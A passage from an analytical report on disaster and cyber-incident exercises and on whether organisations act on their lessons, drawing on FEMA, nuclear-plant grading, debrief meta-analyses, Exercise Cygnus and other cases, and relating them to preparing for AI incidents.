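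When staff leave, an organisation can lose the people who remember why an action mattered. This is a current concern at FEMA, which has lost thousands of staff. Newhouse (2026) reported that Representative Bennie Thompson, who also criticised FEMA's handling of exercise lessons in 2012, said the cuts had deprived it of "critical institutional knowledge". Thompson is a Democrat and a political opponent of the administration that made the cuts, but it is plausible that they had this effect. A strong improvement plan partly protects against this loss by assigning each action to a post and recording the cause of the problem.

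When an organisation keeps a finding secret, other organisations cannot learn from it, and sometimes its own staff cannot either. The British government did not publish its report on Exercise Cygnus, a 2016 rehearsal for pandemic influenza, until 2020. US law requires national-level exercises, but their results are not public, according to Legis1, citing the Congressional Research Service. FEMA's regional staff told GAO that they could not see what happened to a problem after they passed it up to headquarters. By contrast, New York City officials said that FEMA's public report on the 2017 hurricanes had helped them prepare for delays in federal assistance, for instance by arranging emergency housing.

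People are less candid in a report they could lose their jobs over, and others learn little from a public report full of compliments. The Aviation Safety Reporting System partly solves this problem for aviation. Pilots, controllers and mechanics report incidents in confidence to a programme run with NASA, and the aviation regulator has promised not to use their reports against them in enforcement. Other pilots can then learn from a mistake without knowing who made it.

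The last way lessons are lost is that nobody tests the corrections again. FEMA carried ten of TOPOFF 4's 54 corrective actions, or 19 per cent, into its 2009 national exercise. It had decent reasons for leaving out the rest. The 2009 exercise focused on keeping terrorists out of the country, so it had no contaminated city in which to retest recovery, and planners wanted to cover other threats over time. Other agencies planned or held exercises on some of the remaining actions. But an organisation that changes its theme every year may take a long time to discover that a correction failed, and by then different people will be doing the work.

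In 2020, FEMA was tracking lessons in Excel files. It had adopted a military database after an earlier GAO recommendation but had since abandoned it. FEMA later set time frames for reviews and, in June 2022, launched an Issue Resolution System to track problems from major disasters. GAO has now closed all four recommendations from its 2020 report as implemented, though it said the new system should help "if fully utilized".

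### Lessons that keep coming back

If organisations lose findings this often, the same problems should keep appearing in reports. To check this, Donahue and Tuohy (2006), in *Lessons We Don't Learn*, read government reports on large incidents from the previous two decades, including the Oklahoma City bombing, the September 11 attacks and Hurricane Katrina. They left out exercises. They then spent a day with 11 experienced incident managers from large American cities and asked what goes wrong every time. The managers named much the same problems as they had found in the reports: uncoordinated command, failed communications, weak plans, shortages of resources and poor public information.

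The study is suggestive but rather weak as a measurement. Donahue and Tuohy call it exploratory and did not use formal coding, so another reader might sort the reports differently. The categories are also very broad. Nearly any disaster strains communications, but a radio failure in New York and a flooded telephone exchange in New Orleans may not be the same lesson. The incidents also mostly struck different places, so a repeated problem does not necessarily mean that one organisation failed twice. The best evidence of failure to learn comes from individual testimony. A chief from Oklahoma City said that after the bombing his colleagues believed they were ready for the next major incident, and then had the same problems again.

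The managers said that writing a report makes people feel they have learned, so they skip the practice. Under stress, responders then go back to habits they trust, even ones that failed last time. Experiments may show that debriefing helps the people who take part, but most of those who respond next time will not have been there. In the managers' experience, many responders miss any given exercise because it falls on another shift, and those who attend seldom get a second try.

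The managers also described a lesson that spread quickly. After the shooting at Columbine High School in 1999, American police changed their procedure for active gunmen within about 18 months, and the managers said every SWAT team in the country adopted the new one. They credited public fear, the local police's admission that they had handled the shooting badly, and a network that sent the new procedure to every department. The fire service took five years, during which a number of firefighters died, to establish rapid intervention teams, which rescue trapped colleagues, although many in the service already knew the teams were needed. Exercises rarely frighten the public, so there is usually no such pressure to act on their findings.

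### Graded exercises around nuclear plants

US nuclear power plants and the governments around them work under much stricter rules, which arose from the confused response to the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Two days into the accident, state officials received conflicting advice about evacuation, and the governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave. At the time, a plant could operate without federal approval of the surrounding area's emergency plans. On 7 December 1979, President Carter transferred the lead federal role in offsite planning to FEMA from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors (Wisconsin Emergency Management, *Radiological Incident Phases*, 2017). The next year, the NRC made adequate offsite preparedness a condition of running a plant.

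Each site now holds a full exercise with its neighbours at least every two years. FEMA grades the state, local and tribal governments, and the NRC inspects the company that operates the plant. Neither relies on the participants' own account of how the exercise went. FEMA's evaluators use standard criteria. In 2001 FEMA opened a new set to public comment for 60 days, and it brought them into force in January 2002, so participants can find out in advance what the evaluators will look for.

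If a county tells the wrong neighbourhoods to evacuate during a nuclear plant exercise, FEMA may record a Level 1 finding. This is its most serious category, and it covers failures that put in doubt whether officials could protect people living near the plant. The county then normally has 120 days to correct the problem and demonstrate the correction, often in a drill or exercise limited to the part that failed. Lesser findings can usually wait for the next regular exercise. Under NRC regulations, if the commission finds that preparedness does not give reasonable assurance of protecting the public, and nobody corrects the deficiencies within four months, it must decide whether to shut the reactor down or take other enforcement action.

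The threat falls on the power company even when the county made the mistake. This gives an organisation with money a strong reason to help one that has little, though it looks unfair, and plant operators commonly pay for sirens, equipment and training in the surrounding area. The arrangement deals with several of the ways findings disappear, because a serious finding has an owner, a deadline, someone willing to pay and an evaluator who comes back to check.

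The regime also has drawbacks. Donahue and Tuohy's incident managers complained that exercises were already too punitive. Evaluators had a correct answer in mind but criticised people for missing it without having revealed it, so responders stayed away or hid their problems. Publishing the criteria addresses the complaint about hidden answers but not the fear of failing, and it encourages participants to rehearse for the grade. The exercises also involve little surprise. The Federal Radiological Monitoring and Assessment Center advises planners who want its support to ask at least 18 months to two years before the graded exercise. No American plant has since had an accident that required a mass evacuation, so nobody can compare the grades with a real response. The regime shows that a government can force organisations to correct and retest known weaknesses. This very likely makes people near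 the plants safer, but that is unproven.

Voluntary exercises usually have none of this pressure. After Cyber Storm, each company decides what to do about its own findings. A company can ignore its improvement plan without its customers or the other participants knowing. No-fault exercises probably do encourage candour, though, which is still valuable when organisers are trying to find problems.

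AI incident exercises are closer to Cyber Storm than to a nuclear exercise. CISA used its AI exercises to help write a playbook, but following it is voluntary. A regulator copying the nuclear model would need the power to stop a company from operating a system and a settled procedure to grade the company against. That procedure is still mostly missing for control incidents, and grading people against a guess could train them in the wrong response. Companies could adopt the repeat test without either. If an AI developer finds in March that nobody on the night shift can revoke an agent's access, it could invite an outside observer back in July to watch the night shift try again.

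## What controlled studies show about the effect of exercises

Showing that an exercise improved performance requires comparing people who took part with similar people who did not. If a night shift fails to revoke an AI agent's access in March but succeeds in July, the reason may be a better engineer hired in May rather than the exercise. Researchers have rarely made such comparisons for exercises of any size. They have made them much more often for debriefs, the discussions that follow an exercise or a piece of work, so most of the good evidence is about this one part of an exercise.

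### Four outcomes

Trainers often use Donald Kirkpatrick's four levels of evaluation: reaction, learning, behaviour and results. *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness*, a review of exercises for ambulance crews and other early responders, sorts its studies this way. For emergencies, separating behaviour in a simulation from behaviour in a real event is more useful. Northfield Foods could measure four things after its exercise.

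| Outcome | What Northfield would record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Staff say the exercise was useful and they feel better prepared | People can gain confidence without getting any better |
| Knowledge | Staff can say, in a written test, when to call the cloud provider | Someone who knows this may still forget it under pressure |
| Behaviour in a later simulation | Minutes until the team calls the provider in a new exercise | Players expect trouble, and may have learned the exercise instead of the job |
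| Behaviour in a real event | Minutes until the team calls during a genuine intrusion | Intrusions differ, so a fast call may only mean an easy case |

Participants' satisfaction is the easiest outcome to measure. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* reports that after PanPRET-1, a tabletop exercise about a respiratory pandemic, more than 85 per cent of participants in the Cook Islands and Mongolia agreed that they were better prepared for a future health emergency. They may well have been better prepared, but their answers are evidence only of their confidence.

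### How much debriefs help

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (2013), combined 46 samples from 31 studies, covering 2,136 individuals or teams. They counted only measures of performance, such as simulator scores, hospital records and ratings, though participants gave some of the ratings themselves. On average, debriefing improved performance by 0.67 standard deviations.

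A standard deviation measures how much scores typically vary. Suppose companies like Northfield take an average of 60 minutes to call their provider, with a standard deviation of 15 minutes. An effect of 0.67 would bring the average down to about 50 minutes.

The paper also describes the result as a 25 per cent improvement. That figure matches a change in rank, not a 25 per cent increase in speed. If scores follow a bell curve, the average team that debriefed would do better than about 75 per cent of teams that didn't, instead of 50 per cent.

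Three samples had very large effects, between 2.8 and 4.7 standard deviations, and without them the average falls to 0.54. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli prefer the full sample because they found nothing that explained the outliers, but the lower figure is safer to rely on. An effect of 0.54 is worthwhile for a discussion that lasted 18 minutes on average, since it means that a randomly chosen team that had debriefed would outperform a randomly chosen team that had not about 65 per cent of the time.

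In 17 of the samples, researchers compared people who debriefed with a separate group who didn't. In the other 29, they compared the same people before and after, so ordinary practice could account for some of the gain. With outliers excluded, the two designs gave similar results, 0.52 and 0.56, which is reassuring. But in the cleanest design, both groups do the exercise and only one discusses it afterwards. That comparison measures what the discussion added, not whether the exercise was more useful than spending the same time reading the plan.

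The average effect also varied with the type of measurement, from 0.58 in studies that used objective measures to 1.07 in those that relied on somebody's judgement. Assessors who know which teams debriefed may be inclined to see improvement.

Keiser and Arthur later pooled 61 studies and found a larger effect, 0.79, but they included more kinds of outcome. QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a research summary for child welfare agencies, lists satisfaction and confidence among the outcomes, along with knowledge, teamwork and task performance. The larger effect is therefore not evidence that debriefs improve performance more than the earlier work suggested.

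Planners can be fairly confident that a debrief is worth holding but much less confident about who should lead it, because the two meta-analyses differ. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found an effect of 0.75 with a facilitator and 0.25 without one, but only two samples lacked a facilitator. In Keiser and Arthur's later, larger collection, teams working on their own teamwork did better when they led the discussion themselves. Keiser and Arthur also found that recordings and documents helped, whereas Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found little difference.

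There are reasons to be cautious about the average itself. In a guide for health educators, the Australian Catholic University rates the overall quality of the 2013 evidence as modest because the analysis mixed randomised with non-randomised studies and their results varied widely. Only two of the 31 studies were unpublished, and studies that find no effect are less likely to reach a journal. In one such study, a thesis titled *Examining the Effectiveness of the After Action Review*, psychology students held reviews with their classroom groups over a semester, and the reviews did not improve performance overall. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's checks found no sign of publication bias but could not rule it out.

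They also counted a session as a debrief only if participants worked out lessons for themselves, about specific events, with more than one source of information and without fear of punishment. A hotwash can meet those conditions, but a federal inspector's evaluation of a county's response to a simulated nuclear accident does not, nor does an after-action report emailed two months later.

### Whether the benefit lasts

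Most studies test people soon after training, but the emergency an organisation rehearsed may come years later. *After-Action Reviews and Long-Term Performance* (Muñoz, Cortéz and colleagues, 2022) used a delay of about 12 weeks. Chilean students, randomly assigned to two groups, learned to escape from a burning office building in a computer simulation. After each of four practice sessions, one group spent ten minutes answering questions such as what had helped, what had gone wrong and what they would do next time, while the other group read unrelated literary passages. The students later returned to escape from a burning hotel, and 84 of the original 96 completed both phases.

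After each session, students who had debriefed said they had learned more, by a large margin of 0.78 to 1.03 standard deviations. But after adjustment for their starting scores, they did not improve significantly faster during training, retain significantly more after 12 weeks or recover their skill significantly faster. Relying only on a questionnaire at the end of training would therefore have made debriefing look effective.

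The experiment is weaker evidence that debriefs fail to prevent forgetting, because there was little forgetting to prevent. The average score across the whole sample fell by only about 70 points after the break, from well over 1,000, and the fall was not statistically significant. A sample of 84 can also miss a small benefit. The experiment didn't test coordination, because the students played alone, although they discussed their results in pairs.

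Muñoz and colleagues found only one earlier study that properly isolated the long-term effect of debriefing. In that randomised trial, published in 2009, anaesthetists managed a simulated crisis and some of them then had a debrief. Six to nine months later, the debriefed group scored 3.5 per cent higher than before, while the control group had not changed. The participants were professionals and the delay was realistic, but the gain was small, perhaps because they had practised only once. In another study, of cardiac life support, the control group had no practice on the simulator before the test, so the effect of the debrief cannot be separated from the effect of practice.

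Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's collection includes six samples from real work rather than training simulations, though not necessarily from emergencies. The average effect in these samples was 0.56. This suggests that debriefs can help outside training, but it doesn't show that rehearsing a crisis helps a company handle a real one months later.

### Reviews of health-emergency exercises

Public health agencies have held exercises for decades, but the evidence there also appears limited. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, a rapid review, found 15 relevant articles, ten of which described and evaluated a single exercise. Another article reviewed 64 studies to examine how people evaluate exercises and where those evaluations fall short.

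An evaluation of a single exercise can usually, at best, compare the same participants before and after it. One of the more careful examples is a 2019 virtual tabletop exercise about emergencies involving children. Its organisers surveyed participants before and after the exercise, and again one and six months later, and had independent evaluators observe it. The follow-up surveys could show whether people still felt prepared and remembered what they had planned to do. Without a comparison group, though, they could not separate the effects of the exercise from those of everything else that happened to participants in those six months.

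Other searches show the same shortage. *Developing and psychometric testing of the evaluation tool for disaster exercises* started with 5,578 documents and ended with ten papers that reported an evaluation of a health exercise. The researchers were looking for questionnaire material rather than counting experiments, but ten is still very few for such a common activity.

Some of this is understandable, because large emergencies are rare and researchers have too few of them to test statistically what makes a response succeed. *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems' Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* makes this point, and notes that the United States had spent well over $20 billion on health security since 2002 with many anecdotes of improvement but little systematic data. Rarity does not explain the lack of control groups in simulations, though, because organisers can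 hold a simulation whenever they like.

### Cybersecurity teams at the table

Three 2026 papers study tabletop exercises about cyber incidents, which are closer to the incidents AI systems might cause. All three come from a group around Masaryk University in the Czech Republic and use its INJECT software. The software delivers injects to each team, provides simulated email and security tools, and records what the team does. It also tracks "milestones", the tasks that the designers expect a team to complete, such as blocking a malicious website.

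Borchers, Švábenský and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises*, studied which teams complete their milestones. They analysed 76 participants, nearly all students, in 23 teams from the Czech Republic and Estonia. Coders classified the teams' emails using Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks mental tasks from remembering a fact to creating something new. The researchers compared the most demanding email in each exchange with the level the milestone required. A team that replied "Thanks for the info" when it needed to draft a public statement would have a large mismatch.

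Each one-point increase in mismatch, on a scale from zero to two, reduced the odds of completing a milestone by about 35 per cent. A team with a 50 per cent chance would drop to 39 per cent. But the email coding explained only about 4 per cent of the variation in results. The scale also treated a missing email as the worst mismatch, even though some tasks, such as blocking an address, needed no email.

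A statistical model that used the text of emails and the software's logs did better. Given one completed milestone and one missed milestone, it ranked them correctly about 80 per cent of the time, which could help an instructor notice a team in trouble. However, the model relied on what teams did during the same exercise. Borchers and colleagues did not test anyone before or afterwards, so their results show which teams succeeded at an exercise but not whether they learned anything from it.

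Any study of learning also needs a reliable way to score teams. Švábenský, Vykopal and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment in Team Problem-Solving Exercises in Computing Education*, studied scoring with the same 23 teams, so the two papers' samples are not independent. They had language models grade the teams' emails from zero to two for clarity, suitability for the reader and correct English. Two human instructors typically differed by 0.32 points. GPT-4o differed from the agreed human score by 1.10 points, and the newer GPT-5.2 by 0.71. One team, whose messages included "!Check your email password and what you have sent!!!!!!!!!", got zero from the instructors on every criterion and full marks from GPT-4o.

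The error fell by about a third from one model to the next, so the poor result may soon be out of date. A simpler method grouped teams by which milestones they reached and when. Teams in the same group had more similar scores from the instructors than chance would predict. An instructor can use the groups to see that four teams all forgot the data protection officer, but not to judge whether a team's unusual solution was a good one. Švábenský and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure an instructor expects is not necessarily the only correct one.

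The largest of the three studies has the weakest design. *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from 25 exercises with 743 trainees, using questionnaires and discussions among eight instructors. The number of different people was probably much lower than 743, because several exercises took place in a course for the same kind of student over the same two years. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers were evaluating software their own group had developed. Their report of better engagement and collaboration is therefore not strong evidence of an effect.

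The practical observations from Vykopal and colleagues are more useful. Three people made a good team, while larger teams often left someone with little to do. Exercises stalled when trainees skipped a step that the designer had thought obvious. Trainees consistently wanted more time to debrief than the schedule allowed, and Vykopal and colleagues warn that without a structured discussion, people leave with nothing specific to act on. This warning is consistent with the meta-analyses, but it is an opinion they did not test.

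### From five people to two hundred organisations

These findings apply only partly to large exercises. Teams in the 2013 meta-analysis averaged about five people, few enough for everyone to speak during an 18-minute debrief. Cyber Storm IX was far larger. Its organisers could hold hundreds of small debriefs within companies, which the evidence supports, but participants in a single debrief for everyone would spend most of it listening.

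In these studies, the people who debriefed also took the next test. But an organisation has to pass the lesson on to others, and the audits of corrective actions suggest that it often fails to.

The student exercises also had correct answers that instructors knew in advance. The malicious address needed blocking, and instructors could count who blocked it. When an AI agent behaves in a way nobody has seen before, responders may disagree about whether to shut it down immediately or watch it long enough to learn what it has accessed or changed. Practice at reaching known milestones might help them decide by making them calmer and better at sharing information, but it might also teach them to look for an expected answer when there isn't one.

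Finally, the students in each team shared a goal. Teams worked separately, and instructors played the outsiders who wrote to them. In a real incident, a cloud provider may withhold information because it fears a lawsuit, and an AI developer may want its lawyers to approve a warning that a victim needs immediately. Competitors may also be less candid in a debrief than classmates are. But organisations that have never worked together have more to learn about one another than three students on the same course. Large exercises could therefore be either more or less valuable than the small studies imply.

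### What a stronger study would look like

A better study would assign organisations to exercises at random. Half could take part this year and the other half next year, so none would miss out, and researchers could test both groups in between. The group that waits should spend the same amount of time on something else plausibly useful, such as a workshop on their response plan. Otherwise any difference might come from having spent time thinking about emergencies, rather than from the exercise itself.

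The test should be an unannounced functional exercise six to twelve months later, with whoever is on shift. Evaluators should not know which organisations had rehearsed. They should record actions and times, such as how long it took to warn an affected customer, instead of asking people how prepared they felt. Northfield's emergency call is the right sort of measure. To find out whether practice helps with unfamiliar incidents, researchers would also need to have some organisations rehearse an incident like the one in the test, some rehearse a quite different one and some rehearse none.

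A comparison of two groups needs about 110 organisations to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.54. If the true effect were half as large, it would need more than 400. Cyber Storm IX involved over 200 organisations, so recruiting 110 may be feasible. But organisations that take part in the same exercise influence one another, so one exercise with 200 participants is closer to one observation than to 200. For multi-party exercises, researchers would have to randomise whole groups, such as a utility with its suppliers and local authorities, and run many small exercises instead of one large one. Language models could play some of the missing organisations to save money, if the models behaved enough like those organisations.

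Researchers could then follow the same organisations through real incidents. Phishing, outages and compromised accounts are common enough to study, unlike catastrophes, and companies already record when they detected a problem and whom they told. If organisations that had rehearsed reported these incidents sooner over the next two years than those that had not, that would be evidence about real behaviour.

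## Exercises that were followed by the real event

A few large exercises came shortly before an emergency much like the one they simulated, and official inquiries later examined what officials had done between the two. These cases show how people behaved under real pressure, but each is a single story, and people usually tell it because of how it ended. Nobody has tracked randomly chosen organisations from an exercise to a catastrophe.

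### Hurricane Pam and Hurricane Katrina

In July 2004, officials spent five days at Louisiana's emergency operations centre in Baton Rouge planning for a fictional storm called Hurricane Pam. It had winds of 120 miles an hour, and its surge overtopped the levees and flooded 80 per cent of New Orleans, according to AlabamaWX's *On This Date in 2004* (2017). State and local officials had sought federal money for such planning since 1999, and FEMA hired a contractor in May 2004. The exercise was closer to a workshop than a test, since it was meant to drive the writing of response plans, as the contractor later told the Senate Homeland Security Committee.

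The participants confirmed that such a storm would overwhelm state and local agencies and that they would need federal help. But Senator Susan Collins, who chaired the committee, said that FEMA had reduced the funding, so the planners left out an evacuation and simulated a weaker storm than they had intended. Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006) reported that a follow-up session was delayed until July 2005 and that nobody produced further planning documents in time.

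Katrina struck on 29 August 2005. It killed more than 1,500 people, and tens of thousands along the Gulf Coast went without essentials for almost a week, according to the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Hurricane Katrina* (2006). The committee concluded that Pam and other exercises had put federal, state and local officials on notice of what such a storm could do. It added that Louisiana should have thought harder about filling the gaps in federal funding.

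State and local officials replied that they had used ideas from Pam and that these had reduced the damage. They may be right, but Pam's effect is hard to separate from that of Hurricane Ivan, which threatened New Orleans in September 2004 and caused enormous traffic jams. Louisiana revised its evacuation routes afterward, and most people with cars got out before Katrina. Many of those stranded had no car, and according to Collins, evacuation was the subject the cuts had removed.

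### Crimson Contagion

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had even less time to act on its findings. Its Crimson Contagion exercises, about a strain of bird flu that had begun to spread between people, ran from January to August 2019. They began with a tabletop exercise inside the department and ended with a four-day functional exercise, according to a presentation by the City of Chicago (2019). The functional exercise covered 12 states and all ten federal health regions. In the scenario, tourists carried the flu out of China. It became a pandemic 47 days after the first outbreak, and by then officials expected 110 million Americans to fall ill.

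HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) begins its key findings with legal authority, funding and planning. HHS had a draft in October 2019 and dated the final version January 2020, the month the United States confirmed its first case of COVID-19. HuffPost, citing a New York Times investigation, reported that the Trump administration had done little about many of the lessons.

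That criticism is fair, though five months is very little time for some of these fixes. Only Congress can change a statute, and new money for vaccine factories or masks takes more than five months to have any effect. Officials could have decided more quickly which department would lead and whom the states should ask for supplies.

The later inquiries suggest the delay had started long before 2019. A report by the Democratic majority on the Senate Homeland Security Committee (2022) noted that officials and experts had warned of planning deficiencies for decades. It concluded that the initial federal response had not reflected the severity of the crisis. If the report is right, officials could already have known most of what they learned from Crimson Contagion, and another exercise a few years earlier might have made little difference.

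### Exercise Cygnus and the wrong virus

Britain held Exercise Cygnus over three days in October 2016, more than three years before the COVID-19 pandemic. More than 950 people took part, from government departments, health services, prisons and eight local resilience forums, which bring together an area's emergency services and councils. They worked in real time, mostly from their usual offices, and the exercise centred on four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's national crisis centre. The scenario began in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that could infect half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. A vaccine had been ordered but had not arrived.

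According to Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2020), the command structures were sound, but the country's plans, policies and capability were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Some plans referred to bodies that no longer existed. Some organisations had no written plan and relied on staff who remembered the 2009 swine flu. The report listed 22 lessons.

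In March 2017 the UK government set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to act on the 22 lessons from Exercise Cygnus. The board completed a draft emergency bill and some work on handling large numbers of deaths. It did not meet for a year from November 2018, while officials concentrated on Operation Yellowhammer, the planning for leaving the European Union without a deal. In June 2020, work on 14 of the 22 lessons was still incomplete, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*. Yellowhammer only partly explains the delay, because the board had already missed its original deadline of early 2018.

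Making every correction would still have left a large gap. By week seven of the scenario, the virus was everywhere, and players had to manage its consequences with no opportunity to try to stop it. The Inquiry found that no exercise in any of the four nations had covered mass testing, mass contact tracing, compulsory distancing or lockdowns. Scotland had carried out 14 of the 22 recommendations by the time COVID-19 arrived, but it still had no testing and tracing system that it could scale up.

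At a meeting in February 2017, ministers had come close to noticing the gap when they agreed that officials should consider asking non-essential workers to stay at home, plan for pandemics with different characteristics, and look at more radical ways of controlling transmission. None of these entered the board's work plan.

Exercise Alice, a smaller exercise in February 2016, had also raised the question of isolation. It simulated an outbreak of MERS, a deadly disease caused by a coronavirus, that grew from three patients to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 possible contacts. Participants wanted a briefing on South Korea, which had quarantined about 17,000 people during its 2015 outbreak, and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation. The health department didn't assign the actions to anyone, and officials finished neither piece of work. Alice involved a coronavirus,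 as the Covid-19 pandemic later did, but only a small outbreak, while Cygnus simulated a national emergency caused by influenza. Nobody at the department or Public Health England combined the two scenarios and asked how Britain might slow a new disease on a national scale.

Some of the lessons about influenza did apply to COVID-19. Local responders in Cygnus doubted that social care could look after the patients whom hospitals planned to move out, which would be a problem in any severe pandemic. The draft bill also gave the government a starting point for the Coronavirus Act 2020. Rehearsing consequences that recur across emergencies, such as overloaded services and missing staff, therefore seems useful even when the next emergency has a new cause, but players who join after containment has failed don't learn how to contain an emergency.

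The Inquiry concluded that Britain would have been "far better prepared" if it had acted on its exercises and held better ones. It is hard to disagree, but the conclusion is counterfactual. South Korea and Taiwan, the Inquiry's examples of good preparation, had learned from real outbreaks, so they are weak evidence that an exercise would have had the same effect.

### What changed in Exercise Pegasus

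The Inquiry recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, covering every stage from the first outbreak to later waves. The government responded with Exercise Pegasus in 2025.

| | Cygnus, 2016 | Pegasus, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | Influenza | An invented enterovirus from a fictional island |
| Stage at the start | Week seven | Emergence, then containment and mitigation |
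| Timing | Three consecutive days | 18 September, 9 October and 30 October, with a recovery phase planned for 2026 |
| Participants | More than 950 | 6,000 professionals in each phase |
| Public reaction | Players relied on untested assumptions | 16 focus groups and four surveys, with 2,000 members of the public |

*Introduction and principles (UK wide)* (2026) explains that the UK government chose the virus to test plans against a threat the country had not met before. According to a ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament (2025), the exercise started when the disease emerged. This gave players a chance to contain it, which players in Cygnus did not have. The focus groups addressed another weakness of Cygnus, where players had discussed mass burials and rationing hospital care without knowing how the public might react.

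In a House of Lords exchange published on Parallel Parliament (2026), Baroness Finn objected that Pegasus was spread over six weeks and gave participants weeks to recover between phases, whereas a real pandemic is relentless and exhausting. The minister replied that part of the exercise's purpose was to make sure that people and processes were in place and that people knew one another. Lord Scriven said that local forums understood their roles better after the exercise but lacked the money to keep the staff they had trained.

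Few findings from Pegasus have been published so far. The UK government (2026) reported that the exercise had shown a need for clearer decision-making roles, frameworks and guidance, especially for local systems, and promised guidance on what each department must do. Cygnus had already led to a call for a "concept of operations" explaining who does what in a pandemic, which the Cabinet Office produced in 2025, nine years after the exercise.

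The Inquiry also asked for a public report within three months of any exercise. The full report on Pegasus is due in winter 2026, more than a year after the last of the three days. The government can defend that date only by counting the recovery phase as the end of the exercise.

### Plans that mainly reassure

When Matt Hancock became health secretary in 2018, he learned of Cygnus and the board that was following it up. "I found that reassuring," he told the Inquiry, because there was a structure to deal with the problem, but within months the board had stopped meeting.

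The sociologist Lee Clarke described this kind of reassurance in *Mission Improbable* (1999). He argued that organisations have to appear in control of dangers that nobody knows how to control, such as a nuclear war or a huge oil spill at sea. Planners have no relevant experience, so they liken the danger to something familiar and write as if the same methods would work. Clarke called the resulting plans "fantasy documents". Planners often believe what they write. The main effect of the plans is to persuade regulators, the public and the organisation itself that the danger is under control, which can encourage the organisation to take risks it would otherwise avoid.

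Much of the British record fits this argument. Officials treated a plan for influenza as a plan for any pandemic, and the Inquiry complained that institutions had created processes for solving problems instead of solving them. The political scientist Thomas Birkland later extended Clarke's idea to lessons-learned reports, which an agency may write mainly to show that it has done something. The British list of 22 lessons, most of them incomplete, could have served that purpose.

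Defenders of planning reply that even a poor plan gives people something to test, and that writing it introduces them to colleagues they will need. Cygnus supports the first point, because its evaluators tested the national plan and said plainly that it was inadequate. Operation Yellowhammer lends some support to the second, and to the broader claim that preparation can be useful in an emergency nobody planned for. Ministers told the Inquiry that it had provided about 15,000 extra staff, a better understanding of supply chains and larger stocks of critical medicines, all of which helped with COVID-19. But the ministers had approved the diversion of staff, so they had a reason to see its benefits.

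The reply is convincing only when someone tests the plan under conditions in which it could fail, and then pays to fix the weaknesses the test reveals. Clarke's critique is strongest for dangers that no exercise can reproduce, because planners can then invent both the emergency and the success of their response.

### Eligible Receiver and the first cyber command

Eligible Receiver 97 is one of the better-regarded exercises. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff held it in June 1997, and a red team from the National Security Agency attacked military networks without warning their defenders. The attackers played hackers working for North Korea and used publicly available tools. They got into computers at Pacific Command and at the Pentagon's command centre, but only simulated attacks on the power grid and emergency telephone lines. Few defenders noticed, and no single officer had the authority to direct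 a defence of all the military's networks.

Eight months later, intruders entered several unclassified military systems through a known software flaw. The United States was preparing for possible strikes on Iraq, and some officials suspected Iraq was involved. The culprits turned out to be two Californian teenagers and an Israeli who had advised them. In the same year, investigators began to trace a longer series of intrusions that they linked to Russia. In December 1998 the Pentagon created a joint task force to defend its networks, a forerunner of US Cyber Command.

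People who took part often credit the exercise with this reform. The exercise cannot have done much for the response in February 1998, because the military still had nobody in charge of defending all its networks. More plausibly, Eligible Receiver had already persuaded senior officials that the problem was serious, so they moved faster once real intruders appeared. But the intrusions alone might have persuaded them. Unlike Katrina or COVID-19, the episode led to no public inquiry that weighed these explanations, and the government kept the exercise records secret for years. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the memories of people who had reason to be proud of the result.

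### The Boston Marathon bombing

The response to the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing is a stronger case for rehearsal. On 15 April two bombs exploded near the finish line, killing three people and injuring more than 260, several of whom lost legs. Every injured person who reached a hospital alive survived.

Boston's emergency services and hospitals had practised together for years before the marathon bombing of April 2013, including in Urban Shield, a 24-hour exercise the city held in 2011 and 2012. They had worked on problems such as spreading casualties among hospitals so that none would be overwhelmed, and ambulance crews did this after the bombing. Massachusetts's after-action report, published in December 2014, credited joint planning, training and exercises, along with the relationships formed through them.

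The city was also very lucky. Doctors and nurses were already in a medical tent near the finish line, and several major trauma centres were close by. The bombs went off shortly before the hospitals' afternoon shift change, so extra staff were available, and operating theatres were quieter than usual because of a public holiday. A city that had never held an exercise would also have saved many lives under those conditions.

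The police are a rough comparison for the medical teams because they had trained in the same exercises. During the manhunt in Watertown four days later, large numbers of officers turned up without orders and some fired without proper control. The official report criticised both. Rehearsal may have helped the medical teams more because they were doing a larger version of their daily work, whereas few officers had ever joined a manhunt on that scale. That daily experience would also explain part of the hospitals' success, but one city is too little evidence to be sure.

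### A federal agency that had not practised

CISA's advisory of September 2025 describes a breach at a federal civilian agency that had not rehearsed its incident response. CISA, which went to help the agency, does not name it, and some secondary accounts wrongly report that CISA itself was breached. In July 2024, attackers entered the agency's network through a known flaw in GeoServer, an open-source program for sharing maps, and remained undetected for three weeks.

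The agency had never tested its response plan, which had no procedure for bringing in outside help. When CISA's investigators arrived, the agency could not give them remote access to its central store of security logs. They also had to wait for a committee that approves technical changes before installing their own monitoring tools. CISA concluded that a tabletop exercise could have revealed these obstacles in advance.

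This claim is believable because it is narrow. Anyone playing the outside investigator in an exercise would have asked for the logs within minutes. But an exercise probably would not have prevented the intrusion, since the agency had also failed to patch the flaw promptly and had missed an earlier alert. CISA runs and promotes exercises, so it has some interest in the conclusion. It also had no comparable agency with a tested plan to compare the delay against.

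### Exercises with no disaster afterwards

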